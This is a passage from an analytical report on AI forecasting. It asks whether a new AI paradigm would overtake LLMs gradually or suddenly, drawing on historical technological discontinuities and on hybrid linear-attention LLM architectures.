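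Christiano did not claim much certainty either. In the same exchange he gave about 30 per cent to a fast takeoff by his economic test, and 10 to 20 per cent to the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagines. More recently, a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* who had spoken to him a few days earlier reported that he now thought a slow takeoff, by his own definition, only 40 per cent likely. This is second-hand, and many things besides a new paradigm could cause a fast takeoff, but it suggests that the best-known defender of gradual progress no longer considers it the likelier outcome.

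### Whether people notice before the crossover

Greenblatt's second premise is that developers notice a new method and fund it before it leads. Christiano ties this to the size of the field. He said that in a small field nobody pays attention to a new method until it overtakes the best existing one, but in a large field people usually notice it well before then and invest in it a significant fraction of what they spend on the old method. Observers therefore tend to get a lot of data before the new method overtakes the old one.

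His main example was deep learning itself. In 2022 he called it "currently useless for virtually all tasks", but he expected it to overtake people and other software fairly soon in many important areas. It already had plenty of money and researchers, and anyone could see how fast it was improving. Fusion is also on his list, but governments have funded fusion research for decades and it still has not overtaken other sources of electricity. Heavy investment in a new method shows that people consider it promising, but forecasters can't infer from it when, or whether, the method will overtake the old one.

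Investment also changes the trend that the forecaster is extending. Suppose the moderate newcomer attracts attention in year one, when it scores 70, and new investment doubles its rate of improvement to 60 points a year. It then catches up with the old method a little before the end of year two instead of in year three. Early notice is still better than none, but a forecaster who extended the newcomer's past trend would expect the crossover more than a year too late.

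Strong existing models can also delay attention to a new method. A program that could write one coherent page would have been remarkable in 2015, but today it would look like a poor LLM, even if it were a new kind of AI. Its inventors might know that it had learned from a thousandth of the usual data, but customers and most investors would see a product worse than the one they already had. The more capable LLMs become, the better a new method's results must be to impress anyone who isn't looking at the details.

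In the example, if people begin to take a newcomer seriously when it scores half as much as the old method, they notice the moderate one about two years and seven months before the crossover, and the steep one about eight months before. If they wait until it scores 90 per cent as much, they have about seven months with the moderate newcomer and about seven weeks with the steep one. A new laboratory or a large computing cluster can take years to build, so in seven weeks a developer can do little more than reassign the people and machines it already has.

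Specialists may notice much earlier, since they can judge a method by how efficiently it learns or how it improves with compute. But they can't always convince others easily. One participant in the 2022 discussion pointed out that even a society working as hard as it could towards AGI might send many researchers down separate paths. A researcher could have good reasons for optimism about her path, based on experience she cannot quickly pass on to investors or the rest of the field.

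Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over EfficientZero, an example of progress in a neglected line of work. The program, which came out in late 2021, learned to play Atari video games from very little practice. It built on DeepMind's MuZero, and Yudkowsky at first thought that such a large improvement in an area where DeepMind had worked hard might refute Christiano's view. Christiano replied that DeepMind had not designed MuZero to learn from so little practice, and that a much smaller academic group had held the previous record. People had been working on the benchmark for only about two years. He roughly guessed that efficiency had risen fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so he did not find another gain of fourfold or somewhat more very surprising.

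Yudkowsky accepted that this might excuse the gain, but argued that if an important line of AI research could go without serious effort for two years in 2021, the line that finally leads to AGI might too. Christiano answered that many people will usually be trying when a lot of money is at stake. He thought learning Atari games quickly had very little economic relevance, and he did not share Yudkowsky's view that it was close to the main road to AGI. This is a real problem for anyone who relies on markets for early warning, because money goes to methods that look valuable, and a method that will matter enormously in five years may not look valuable yet.

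### Success in the laboratory and success in the market

Christiano's remark that deep learning was useless in 2022 puzzled the commenter, because by then it had beaten other methods on many research tests. The commenter suggested tracking a technology through several levels of maturity: theoretical idea, proof of concept, best results under laboratory conditions, and commercial product. A new method can overtake the old one at different times at different levels. By 2022, deep learning had done so in the laboratory, but perhaps not in the market.

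The commenter doubted that a new paradigm would have to reach the market before it could change the world much. If it did, people outside the laboratory would have until then to prepare. But much of the work on ordinary software goes into making it easy to use and connecting it to other programs, and a dangerous AI might need neither. Turning an idea into a profitable product also involves making it safe and reliable, and a developer who skipped that work could have a very powerful system sooner than one who planned to sell theirs.

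The commenter also gave a reason takeoff could still be slow. Much of the work of turning an idea into a product can be making it run faster. If the first AGI is superintelligent in principle but drastically slow, researchers may need a long time to make it efficient. Greenblatt similarly expects early versions to need a great deal of compute.

A new method would also be harder to hide if it needed a lot of compute. Another participant noted that a handful of people can make a video game that earns tens of millions of dollars, while a self-driving car company has to persuade investors to provide billions before it can build its product. The participant nevertheless thought the first transformative AI might well be more like a small studio's surprise hit, because a small team might find some trick that made AI far more useful. If the trick works on a few ordinary processors, outsiders may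 learn of it only when the team publishes, but many people will hear about it beforehand if it needs a data centre.

### Secrecy and releases

Christiano acknowledged that private projects weaken his argument. A company can put 20 person-years into a method before announcing anything, so a method that improved gradually inside the company seems to outsiders to arrive suddenly. Twenty person-years is forty people working for six months, which a start-up can easily manage. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like AI will do nothing impressive until the last 30 person-years of research, one project of that size could complete two thirds of those 30 person-years in secret. Christiano thought in 2022 that such surprises were becoming rarer and smaller relative to the field.

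Leading developers have since become more secretive about their methods. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in 2023, left out the model's size, architecture and training method. Some laboratories that hope to go beyond current LLMs publish even less. One is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, which he had also co-founded. It raised $1 billion that year, when it had about ten employees, and another $2 billion in 2025. Sutskever said in 2025 that current models generalise much worse than people do and that he had ideas about why, but he declined to explain them publicly.

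Yann LeCun has been far more open. As Meta's chief AI scientist, he and his colleagues published papers and models based on his alternative to LLMs, which learns by predicting abstract features of images and video instead of the next word. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving to found a company to continue this work. Outsiders can test the published models and see how quickly they improve, which they cannot do with Sutskever's ideas.

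These cases give some support to Christiano's claim about funding, because investors paid for new methods that had not yet overtaken LLMs. They give less support to his claim about data. A forecaster who knows only that a small company has raised $3 billion can infer that some well-informed people are hopeful, but has no performance score to plot. The sum is also modest compared with what the largest developers spend on LLMs, so it falls short of the significant fraction he had in mind.

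Even models built on familiar methods can stay inside a company for months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for many months. Because OpenAI announced this result straight away, outsiders could include it in forecasts long before they could use the model.

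A constant delay does not change the shape of the public trend. If every developer held back every model for seven months, the public would see the same curve, including the kink, seven months late. People would have less time to react, but they would not see a jump. A jump appears if developers publish results from the old method promptly but keep the new one secret until after the crossover. Suppose the company with the new, faster-improving method reveals its system only half a year after it has taken the lead. When the company announces it, the best public score rises from 135 to 180, a jump of four and a half years of progress, although the company's internal scores had climbed continuously.

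Infrequent releases have a similar effect. If the developer of the steep newcomer releases a version every month after the crossover, each is about eight points better than the last. If it releases one every six months, each is 50 points better, equal to five years of progress at the old rate. The system improves equally fast in both cases, but with half-yearly releases users can't get used to the versions in between. With the moderate newcomer, half-yearly releases differ by only 15 points. Secrecy and infrequent releases therefore matter most when the new method improves fastest, which is also when people most need to see the intermediate results.

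### New ideas that keep an old trend going

So far we have assumed that the old method keeps improving at the same rate indefinitely. Real methods often slow down, and a new method may then only replace progress that would otherwise have stopped. Another commenter in the 2022 exchange had the impression that ideas that seem qualitatively new surprisingly often sustain an existing exponential trend, without changing its slope on a logarithmic graph.

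The commenter's example came from the chip designer Jim Keller, who has described Moore's law, the long exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as a series of S-curves. Each technique for shrinking transistors works only over a certain range of sizes, and then engineers have to replace it. Although progress with each technique slows, the growth in transistor counts over decades is close to a straight line on a logarithmic graph.

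In the two-curve model, this requires the newcomer to take over at about the time the old method slows. If the old method in the example stopped improving at 130, a newcomer that reached 130 in year three and gained 10 points a year would continue the trend exactly. An observer who saw only the best score might not notice that the method had changed. The moderate and steep newcomers would still bend the trend upwards, because both improve much faster than the old method did.

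It therefore matters whether a trend covers one method or several. A forecaster who extends a trend that already includes several changes of method assumes that new ideas will keep arriving about as often as before and help about as much, which is reasonable if the measure has a long and varied history. A trend fitted to three years of progress in a single kind of LLM has no such history, and a change of paradigm might continue it only by coincidence.

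Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives examples of trends that outlasted predictions of their end. Year after year, the *World Energy Outlook* predicted that additions of solar power would level off, but they kept growing. In early 2026 a team from Wharton, the business school, fitted several curves to data on AI time horizons from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Soon afterwards, the next model did not fit the path that the team considered likely. These cases are a good reason to distrust claims that an exponential is about to flatten. They are weaker evidence about new paradigms, since a trend can also persist because people keep improving the same method or spending more on it.

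Chips may also be an unusually favourable case, because their makers could see the limits of each technique years ahead and had strong reasons to prepare the next one in time. The commenter who brought up Moore's law had no systematic evidence, and suggested that how often new ideas change the slope might be an important point of disagreement. If they rarely do, the best guess is that the old trend will continue after a change of paradigm, but if they often do, that trend is a good guide only up to the crossover.

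Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, has suggested why performance might look smooth even when one technology replaces a completely different one. Someone discussing several technologies with him observed that most had probably improved continuously despite such a change. Ruthenis guessed that new approaches tend to be promising in theory but very bad at first. People experiment with prototypes, and the technology becomes commercially viable once it is at least slightly better than the best version of the old one. Buyers then switch, so the performance of the products in use rises only slightly when they do.

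On this explanation, changeovers are smooth partly because people ignore the newcomer while it is worse and adopt it once it is a little better, so its early climb doesn't appear in the commercial record. The changeover would be smooth with either the moderate newcomer or the steep one, since each scores 130 when it catches up. A forecaster can therefore learn little from a history of smooth changeovers about how fast the successor will improve afterwards.

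Ruthenis also distinguished continuity of performance from continuity of design. His original disagreement was about whether small changes to an LLM could turn it into a qualitatively different kind of system, and he pointed out that smooth scores would not settle that. Two systems can have the same score at the crossover and work in entirely different ways. A forecaster who relied on LLM scaling laws, for instance, would have to fit new ones for the new method, even if the graph of the best available score showed no break.

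## Sudden jumps in other technologies

Most claims about how one technology replaces another, including Ruthenis's, rest on a few remembered examples. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) is more systematic. Its researchers looked for single developments that had moved a technology far ahead of its earlier trend, to learn how often this happens and in what circumstances.

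AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly. The researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, searched for images of steep graphs, and offered to pay for good suggestions. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported rewards of $50 to $500. For each suggestion they investigated, the researchers looked for a measure of natural interest with enough past data. They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and left around fifty suggestions unfinished or untouched.

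To extrapolate a trend, they assumed it was a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly had another shape. They used the average rate between the first and last points of the relevant period. They redid the estimate for each new record, so that they compared it with what an observer could have expected at the time.

They found 63 events that put at least one trend ten years or more ahead. Ten of these produced a robust jump of more than a century, and the other 53 produced smaller or less robust ones. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, a summary by one of the researchers, Grace (2020) counts only five of the 53 as robust. The other 48 departed from trends that were unclear to begin with. The table lists the ten largest robust cases.

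| Event | Year | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, a steamship | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
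| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of mass | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
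| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some sudden jumps have little to do with new methods. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds, and apparently nobody built a larger ship for forty years. The Paris Gun could shell Paris from 75 miles away, but it fired a small payload, wore out its barrels and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. Jumps like these happen when somebody pays for an extreme on one measure and accepts poor results on others. The equivalent in AI would be a sudden increase in spending on a familiar method.

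### Aircraft and missiles that could not yet cross the ocean

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is closer to what Greenblatt describes, because weak versions of the new method had existed for 16 years. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But the first planes flew a few hundred feet, and the crossing requires a range of about 1,600 miles. Planes got faster as their range grew, and in 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours, around four times as fast as the best liner. Ships had been gaining about a fifth of a knot a year, so a sudden gain of 80 knots put the record 351 years ahead of that trend.

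People had been using the partial versions, but that did not make the jump smaller, because a plane that can't cross the Atlantic scores zero on this measure. Progress was much smoother in airspeed, where early planes did score. AI Impacts also examined that record from 1903 to 1976 and found only one jump of more than ten years of progress, a 19-year jump in 1956. Someone who followed aircraft in general, and not just Atlantic crossings, could have seen the Atlantic record coming.

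The first intercontinental ballistic missile, which the Soviet Union tested successfully in 1957, is a similar case. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, so its range depends on its speed. Even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires a speed of about 7,000 knots, so any missile that could cross the ocean had to far exceed the previous record in AI Impacts' series, which was a plane's 288 knots. Shorter-range rockets did give warning, since German V-2 rockets had reached an altitude of 85 kilometres in 1942. Grace thinks that anyone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than plane speeds could plausibly have forecast the jump.

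That forecast also required knowing the threshold, which was the known width of the Atlantic. With AI, people can often extend a steady trend correctly for another year or two, but they don't know what level of the trend corresponds to an important change in the world, according to *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?* from If Anyone Builds It.

### A precursor that came only a year earlier

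A superconductor carries electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. After physicists discovered the first one in 1911, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year. They thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin.

In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducts at around that limit, though nobody had expected this kind of material to work. AI Impacts measures the discovery as a jump of 26 years, but not a robust one. It was surprising mostly for theoretical reasons. The next year a related ceramic worked at over 90 kelvin, 140 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts associates this second ceramic with a marked change in the rate of progress, to 5.7 kelvin a year. By 1988 the record was around 125 kelvin.

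In this case a weaker version came first and immediately drew other researchers into the search, as Greenblatt's first two premises require. But this attention also helped bring about the jump so quickly that a forecaster would have had only about a year to notice that the old trend no longer applied.

Grace wonders whether there was any good reason that researchers found the least impressive ceramic first. She guesses that many unimpressive ones exist, and that one becomes famous only if researchers find it before the more exciting ones. If so, the order was partly luck, and the record might just as well have gone straight from 23 kelvin to over 90.

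### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives improved from roughly half the power of TNT per kilogram to roughly twice. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT per kilogram. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and more than 3,000 years under other ways of estimating the earlier trend. If anything, these figures understate the jump, because they count the weight of the whole nuclear bomb but only the explosive material in conventional ones.

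*What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) gives two physical reasons for such a large jump. One is that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. TNT stores 4.6 megajoules per kilogram, and compressed hydrogen, the most energy-dense chemical fuel in the paper's table, stores 142. Tritium, the least energy-dense nuclear entry, stores over 580,000, and uranium stores about 80 million. Nothing in the table lies between 142 and 580,000, so people could not have reached nuclear weapons by gradually improving chemical ones.

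The other reason is the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Yudkowsky used as a model of self-improving AI. If the piece of uranium or plutonium is too small, too many neutrons escape through its surface and the reaction dies out. The smallest amount that sustains the reaction is the critical mass. Using less material or containing it less well makes a bomb weaker, but both changes let more neutrons escape, and beyond a certain point the bomb doesn't explode. Grace concluded that even if people had known about nuclear reactions for hundreds of years and done a little weapons research every year, they would have gone from having no nuclear bombs to having powerful ones, without feeble ones in between.

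A reader of her post objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. A bomb that uses low-grade plutonium may "fizzle", blowing itself apart before releasing much of its energy. The United States later built the Davy Crockett, a weapon equivalent to only about ten tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed about 23 kilograms, so it was still several hundred times as powerful as the same mass of TNT. Another reader replied that what matters is how difficulty changes with size. If a weak bomb is as hard to build as a strong one, nobody has a reason to build it first.

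The atomic bomb did have partial versions, but they were not explosives. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first reactor with a self-sustaining chain reaction, which initially produced about half a watt. Members of the project thus knew that the central idea worked two and a half years before the first bomb. The project was secret, but even if it had been public, a graph of explosive power would not have included the reactor.

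On cost, the early bombs show no obvious jump. The table gives AI Impacts' estimates in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost of the equivalent of one ton of TNT |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bomb, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bomb, average including development, 1946 | $111,000 |
| US plan of 2013 for 3,000 nuclear weapons | $400 |

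These figures are rough because the price of an early atomic bomb comes from an anecdote and the conventional prices cover only the explosive material. AI Impacts also lacked a long series of earlier prices, so it could not calculate the size of any jump in years of progress. Still, the first nuclear weapons seem unlikely to have been surprisingly cheap for their power.

Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, rejected one apparent explanation for this, that people build things as soon as they become worthwhile, which would prevent sudden jumps in value for money. Nobody had considered a nuclear weapon in earlier years and rejected it as too expensive, because even physicists generally didn't think one was possible until shortly before the war. Once the American government took the idea seriously, it spent about 1 per cent of a year's national income on it. Grace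 suggested that the United States may have kept paying more for speed until the extra expense cancelled out the bomb's natural cost advantage. If so, the war was the reason nuclear and ordinary explosives cost roughly the same. She also pointed out that one plane could deliver a nuclear bomb, while the same explosive power in ordinary bombs took many planes and crews. The cost of destroying a city may therefore have fallen abruptly.

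### Technologies that worked badly at first

Jet-propelled cars are an example of a new method with great potential but no such threshold. A jet engine can drive a car much faster than a piston engine can, but Grace notes that the first jet cars to beat piston cars were not much faster. A badly designed jet car still moves, so engineers could start with poor ones and improve them.

AI Impacts finds that around the arrival of jet cars, the land speed record went from rising by 1.8 miles an hour each year to rising by 164, about 91 times as fast. When the group treated all the records as a single linear trend, it found no jump of ten years, because the new records came so close together. When it divided them into several trends, it found jumps of up to 25 years. A kink this steep technically fits Greenblatt's claim, since people could observe many intermediate speeds, but it would leave them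 little time to react to each one.

A crude version also has to survive long enough for someone to improve it. Daniel Levinthal's *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change* (1998) explains how this can happen, through a process he compares to the formation of new species. Someone applies an existing technology to a new use, which may require only a small technical change. The new users want different things from it and may have more money to spend, so the technology starts to develop separately. Eventually it may become good enough to enter larger markets.

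His main example was wireless communication. In the 1880s Heinrich Hertz built laboratory equipment to produce and detect electromagnetic waves. Guglielmo Marconi adapted the idea to send telegraph messages, which were valuable at sea because no wire could reach a moving ship. Later equipment carried speech and then public broadcasts. Each new use took a fairly modest technical step, even though broadcasting must have seemed revolutionary to people who had never used ship's radio.

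Clayton Christensen described a similar history for computer disk drives in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). Smaller drives held too little data for manufacturers of large computers, but they suited makers of smaller machines. Sales to those customers paid for further improvements, until the small drives could replace the larger ones in large computers too.

Early aircraft fit this account well. They could not cross the Atlantic, but armies wanted them in the First World War, and Alcock and Brown later made the crossing in a modified bomber. Planes appeared on the Atlantic route suddenly because they had already been improving for other uses. Nuclear explosives had no comparable niche, because a bomb too small to explode was useless.

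An early version of a new AI paradigm would have a niche only if somebody preferred it to an LLM. A system that could learn from very little data might be useful in robotics or in sciences where data are scarce, even if it wrote poor English. But LLMs can already do so many tasks passably that they leave fewer niches open than a more specialised technology would. A new method might therefore stay in the laboratory longer, unless developers could build it into their existing products.

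### Computer chess and AlexNet

AI Impacts also measured two trends in AI itself, one of them in chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates chess programs in Elo points, based on their wins and losses against each other. The best program's rating rose in nearly a straight line from 1984 to 2018. AI Impacts earlier dated the one conspicuous jump to 2007 and estimated it at a little over five years of progress. Its later *Historic trends in chess AI* dated the jump to 2008 and put it at four years.

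A change in the test caused part of the jump. The association moved some programs to a computer with a faster processor and eight times as much memory, just as a strong new version of Rybka took the lead. Other rating lists also rose sharply around that time without a hardware change, so the software must have contributed too.

Partial versions are possible in chess because even a poor program can play a whole game, and its rating measures how well it plays. Programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to better than the best human, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. Anyone following the ratings had decades to anticipate superhuman play.

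Image recognition improved less smoothly. In the annual ImageNet contest, programs label photographs, and the best error rate was 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet cut it to 16.4 per cent. At the earlier rate of 2.4 percentage points a year, that improvement would have taken almost four years instead of one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the earlier trend.

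However, cutting an error rate from 2 to 1 per cent is harder than cutting it from 50 to 49 per cent. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error rate, which gives four years, and with its reciprocal, which gives six. Two earlier contests are too few to show which shape the trend had.

AlexNet, a convolutional network, had weaker predecessors too. Networks of this type look for the same small patterns all over an image. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* dates LeNet, a pioneering example, to 1998, and banks used such networks to read handwritten cheques. A partial version had therefore been in niche use for more than a decade, yet the best score on general photographs still jumped by several years' worth of progress when convolutional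 networks took over. This is the closest case in the survey to a change of AI paradigm. It counts against a very strict reading of Greenblatt's claim, but the jump was far smaller than those from nuclear weapons or transatlantic flight.

### How far these cases apply to AI

Of the 38 trends, 32 per cent contained at least one large and robust jump. The researchers went looking for technologies that seemed to have jumped, so AI Impacts treats the figure as at most a loose upper bound for technology in general. The essay *a prior for technological discontinuities* gives a lower estimate of 8 per cent, based on a set of 50 technologies. It counts big jumps in 12 of them and assumes that a third of those would prove large and robust on closer study, which gives 4 in 50. The essay says that even this may be too high.

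The chance of a jump in any particular year is much smaller. Grace reports an average of about one large, robust jump per trend per thousand years. Yet these jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of the progress in the average trend. A forecaster who always extended these trends would have been right nearly every year but would have missed that share of the progress. Grace came to think that jumps were more common than she had previously believed.

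She also noticed that jumps tend to coincide with sharp changes in the rate of progress. Such changes occurred in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump in AI progress shouldn't expect progress to return to its old rate afterwards, as it did in one of the hypothetical series at the start of this report.

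The size of a jump depends on what is measured and what trend it is compared with. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, and the jump of 2,085 years applies only to short messages. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they were following a hyperbola. The hyperbola fits the warships in AI Impacts' data better.

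Jumps were also much more common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to what the product was for. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. AI Impacts found no large jumps in six measures of overall product performance. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who forecasts AI with a broad index of ability, although six trends are not many and such an index may leave out the abilities that matter most.

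It is also unclear which of these technologies AI resembles. If early versions of a new paradigm can work, but badly, as a chess program or a jet car can, the survey gives some reason to expect a kink or a jump of a few years' progress. If the paradigm does nothing useful below some threshold, aircraft and nuclear weapons are better guides. None of the technologies in the survey could do research. A new kind of AI might design its own successors, and its progress after the crossover could then be steeper than any of these 38 trends.

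## Combining partial versions with existing models

Greenblatt's third premise is that developers can use a weak new method to make an LLM somewhat better, so the method doesn't need a niche of its own. If this holds, the overall trend begins to rise before the crossover, and the new method already has users, money and data by the time it can work without an LLM. The size of these effects depends on how well the two methods fit together.

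### Ways to join a new method to an old one

An LLM is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), changes them and passes them on. Developers can replace some of the layers with a different kind. This helps the new kind a great deal, because the remaining layers compensate for its weaknesses and developers can reuse their data, training methods and tests. But the new layers must accept and return numbers in the same format, run quickly on existing chips, and learn by gradient descent, which trains the rest of the network by adjusting every part slightly to reduce the network's errors.

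A separate module for memory or planning can differ more from the rest of the system. In AlphaGo, DeepMind combined neural networks that judged positions and suggested moves with tree search, a much older technique for looking ahead. Neither component had to be good at the other's task, and they only had to share a description of the board and a list of legal moves. For open-ended work such as running a research project, it is much harder to find a description of the situation that a planner can manipulate and the LLM can also use.

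Developers can also start from an LLM's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights hold what the model learned from trillions of tokens, so a new design that starts with them doesn't have to learn English and chemistry again. Copying weights only works where the two networks have matching parts. Distillation, in which a new model learns to reproduce an old model's outputs, requires less similarity. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) is part of a line of research that uses distillation to turn trained transformers into hybrids.

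A system that learns mainly by trial and error can start from records of what people have written and done. It then becomes useful sooner, because it doesn't have to rediscover everything. This requires a learning algorithm that can use such records, and Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about whether a brain-like algorithm could.

The loosest connection is to let an LLM call the new system as a tool. The LLM sends a request in text or code and gets an answer back, so hardly anything inside the two systems has to match, though the LLM must be able to judge when to call the tool and how much to rely on its answers. This gives the new system tasks and paying users, but none of the LLM's knowledge. Conversely, a new system that learned quickly but had little knowledge could call an LLM as a reference.

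Looser connections require less compatibility between the two methods, but they also limit how much each method can benefit from the other. A paradigm very different from LLMs would probably have to start with loose connections.

### What a hybrid does to the two curves

In the earlier example, the old method scored 100 and gained 10 points a year, and both new methods caught up at 130 in year three. Suppose developers build an early version of the new method into the old one, and this adds 3 points in year one, 8 in year two and 15 in year three. From year four they use the new method alone. The table shows the best available score.

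| Year | Moderate newcomer, no hybrid | Moderate newcomer, hybrid | Steep newcomer, no hybrid | Steep newcomer, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 113 | 110 | 113 |
| 2 | 120 | 128 | 120 | 128 |
| 3 | 130 | 145 | 130 | 145 |
| 4 | 160 | 160 | 230 | 230 |
| 5 | 190 | 190 | 330 | 330 |

With the moderate newcomer, the yearly gains up to year four change from 10, 10, 10 and 30 to 13, 15, 17 and 15. A forecaster in year three who expected the latest gain to repeat would predict 162 for year four and be wrong by only 2 points. Without the hybrid, the same forecaster would predict 140 and be wrong by 20. The score still rises faster in year five, by 30, but by then it has been above the old trend for four years.

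The hybrid makes little difference with the steep newcomer. The gain in year four falls from 100 points to 85, and a forecast of 162 would be 68 points too low, which is nearly seven years of progress at the old rate. For the gains in years three and four to be equal, the hybrid would have to add 49 points in year three instead of 15. Even the smaller additions may be too high. The steep newcomer can do nothing by itself for the first 20 months, so it could help in year one only if it contained a component that was useful only inside an LLM.

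Combination can also make progress less smooth. The example assumes that the newcomer's contribution starts small and grows, but an LLM might have everything a task requires except one ability. If the first working version of that ability added 60 points in year two, the best score would go from 110 to 180 in a single year. That is seven years of progress at the old rate, so the score would be six years ahead of the old trend. The newcomer would in effect start with knowledge that it would otherwise have taken years to acquire. Combination therefore smooths the trend only if early contributions are modest, which Greenblatt's third premise doesn't guarantee.

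Some car makers built a hybrid of two generations of technology. A carburettor mixes fuel and air mechanically. During the 1980s car makers replaced it with electronic fuel injection, in which a computer uses sensor readings to calculate how much fuel the engine needs. Nathan Furr and Daniel Snow, who study how companies respond to new technology, looked at manufacturers that had borrowed the sensors and electronic controls to build better carburettors. They found that companies that made these hybrids later did better at fuel injection than companies that moved to it directly.

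The hybrids also improved the old technology shortly before it disappeared, so a late improvement in an old method can be a sign that its successor has arrived. In the example, someone who saw the score reach 145 without knowing what was inside the system might conclude that LLMs were improving faster on their own and had years of progress left. Carburettor makers could use an oxygen sensor without the rest of a fuel-injection system, but AI developers may not have a part of the new paradigm that is useful on its own.

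### Replacing some of the attention layers

The best-documented hybrids among current LLMs replace attention layers. In a standard transformer, each attention layer compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The model also has to store data about every earlier token in a KV cache. Linear-attention layers and the closely related state-space layers instead keep a fixed-size table of numbers and update it as they process the text.

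Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, used a linear layer called Gated DeltaNet. Its table, S, changes with every token:

new S = α × old S × (I − 2βkkᵀ) + vkᵀ

Here v is the information to store, k is the key under which the layer stores it, and I is the identity matrix, which by itself would leave S unchanged. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1, and a lower α makes everything in the table fade faster. The bracketed expression removes some or all of what the layer previously stored under k, and the last term writes v there. To look something up, the layer multiplies S by a query. If β is one half, the old entry disappears completely and a query equal to k returns exactly v. For a text of 32,000 tokens, Merrill and colleagues calculate that a standard attention layer has to store over 500 megabytes, while a Gated DeltaNet layer has to store about one megabyte.

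The drawback of this saving is poor recall, because a small table can't hold everything in a long text. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compares 72 models, with six kinds of linear layer in varying proportions. The proportion made little difference to how well a model predicted text, but models with more full attention were much better at recalling details. The paper recommends three to six linear layers for each full attention layer. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) likewise reports that linear attention alone is weak at retrieval, but that hybrids reach a lower error than pure attention for the same training compute. In this case, the new method has one specific weakness, and a few of the old layers are enough to compensate for it.

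Several developers have built such models at scale. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* describes a hybrid by the company's Qwen team. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents one from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes the chip maker's family of models, which use state-space layers called Mamba-2 with only a few attention layers among them, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) covers the largest of these. For a clean comparison, Merrill and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, copied an existing transformer, Olmo 3, and changed little except three quarters of its attention layers.

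| Hybrid | Parameters (active for each token) | Layers | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 80 billion (3 billion) | Three Gated DeltaNet to one attention | Better than Qwen3-32B for 9.3% of the training compute | Alibaba Cloud |
| Kimi Linear | 48 billion (3 billion) | Three linear to one attention | KV cache up to 75% smaller; up to 6 times faster output with a million tokens of context | Zhang and colleagues |
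| Olmo Hybrid | 7 billion (all) | Three Gated DeltaNet to one attention | Matches Olmo 3 on the MMLU knowledge test after 49% fewer training tokens | Merrill and colleagues |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion (55 billion) | Mostly Mamba-2, few attention | 1.6 to 5.9 times the output speed of three rivals at similar accuracy | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |

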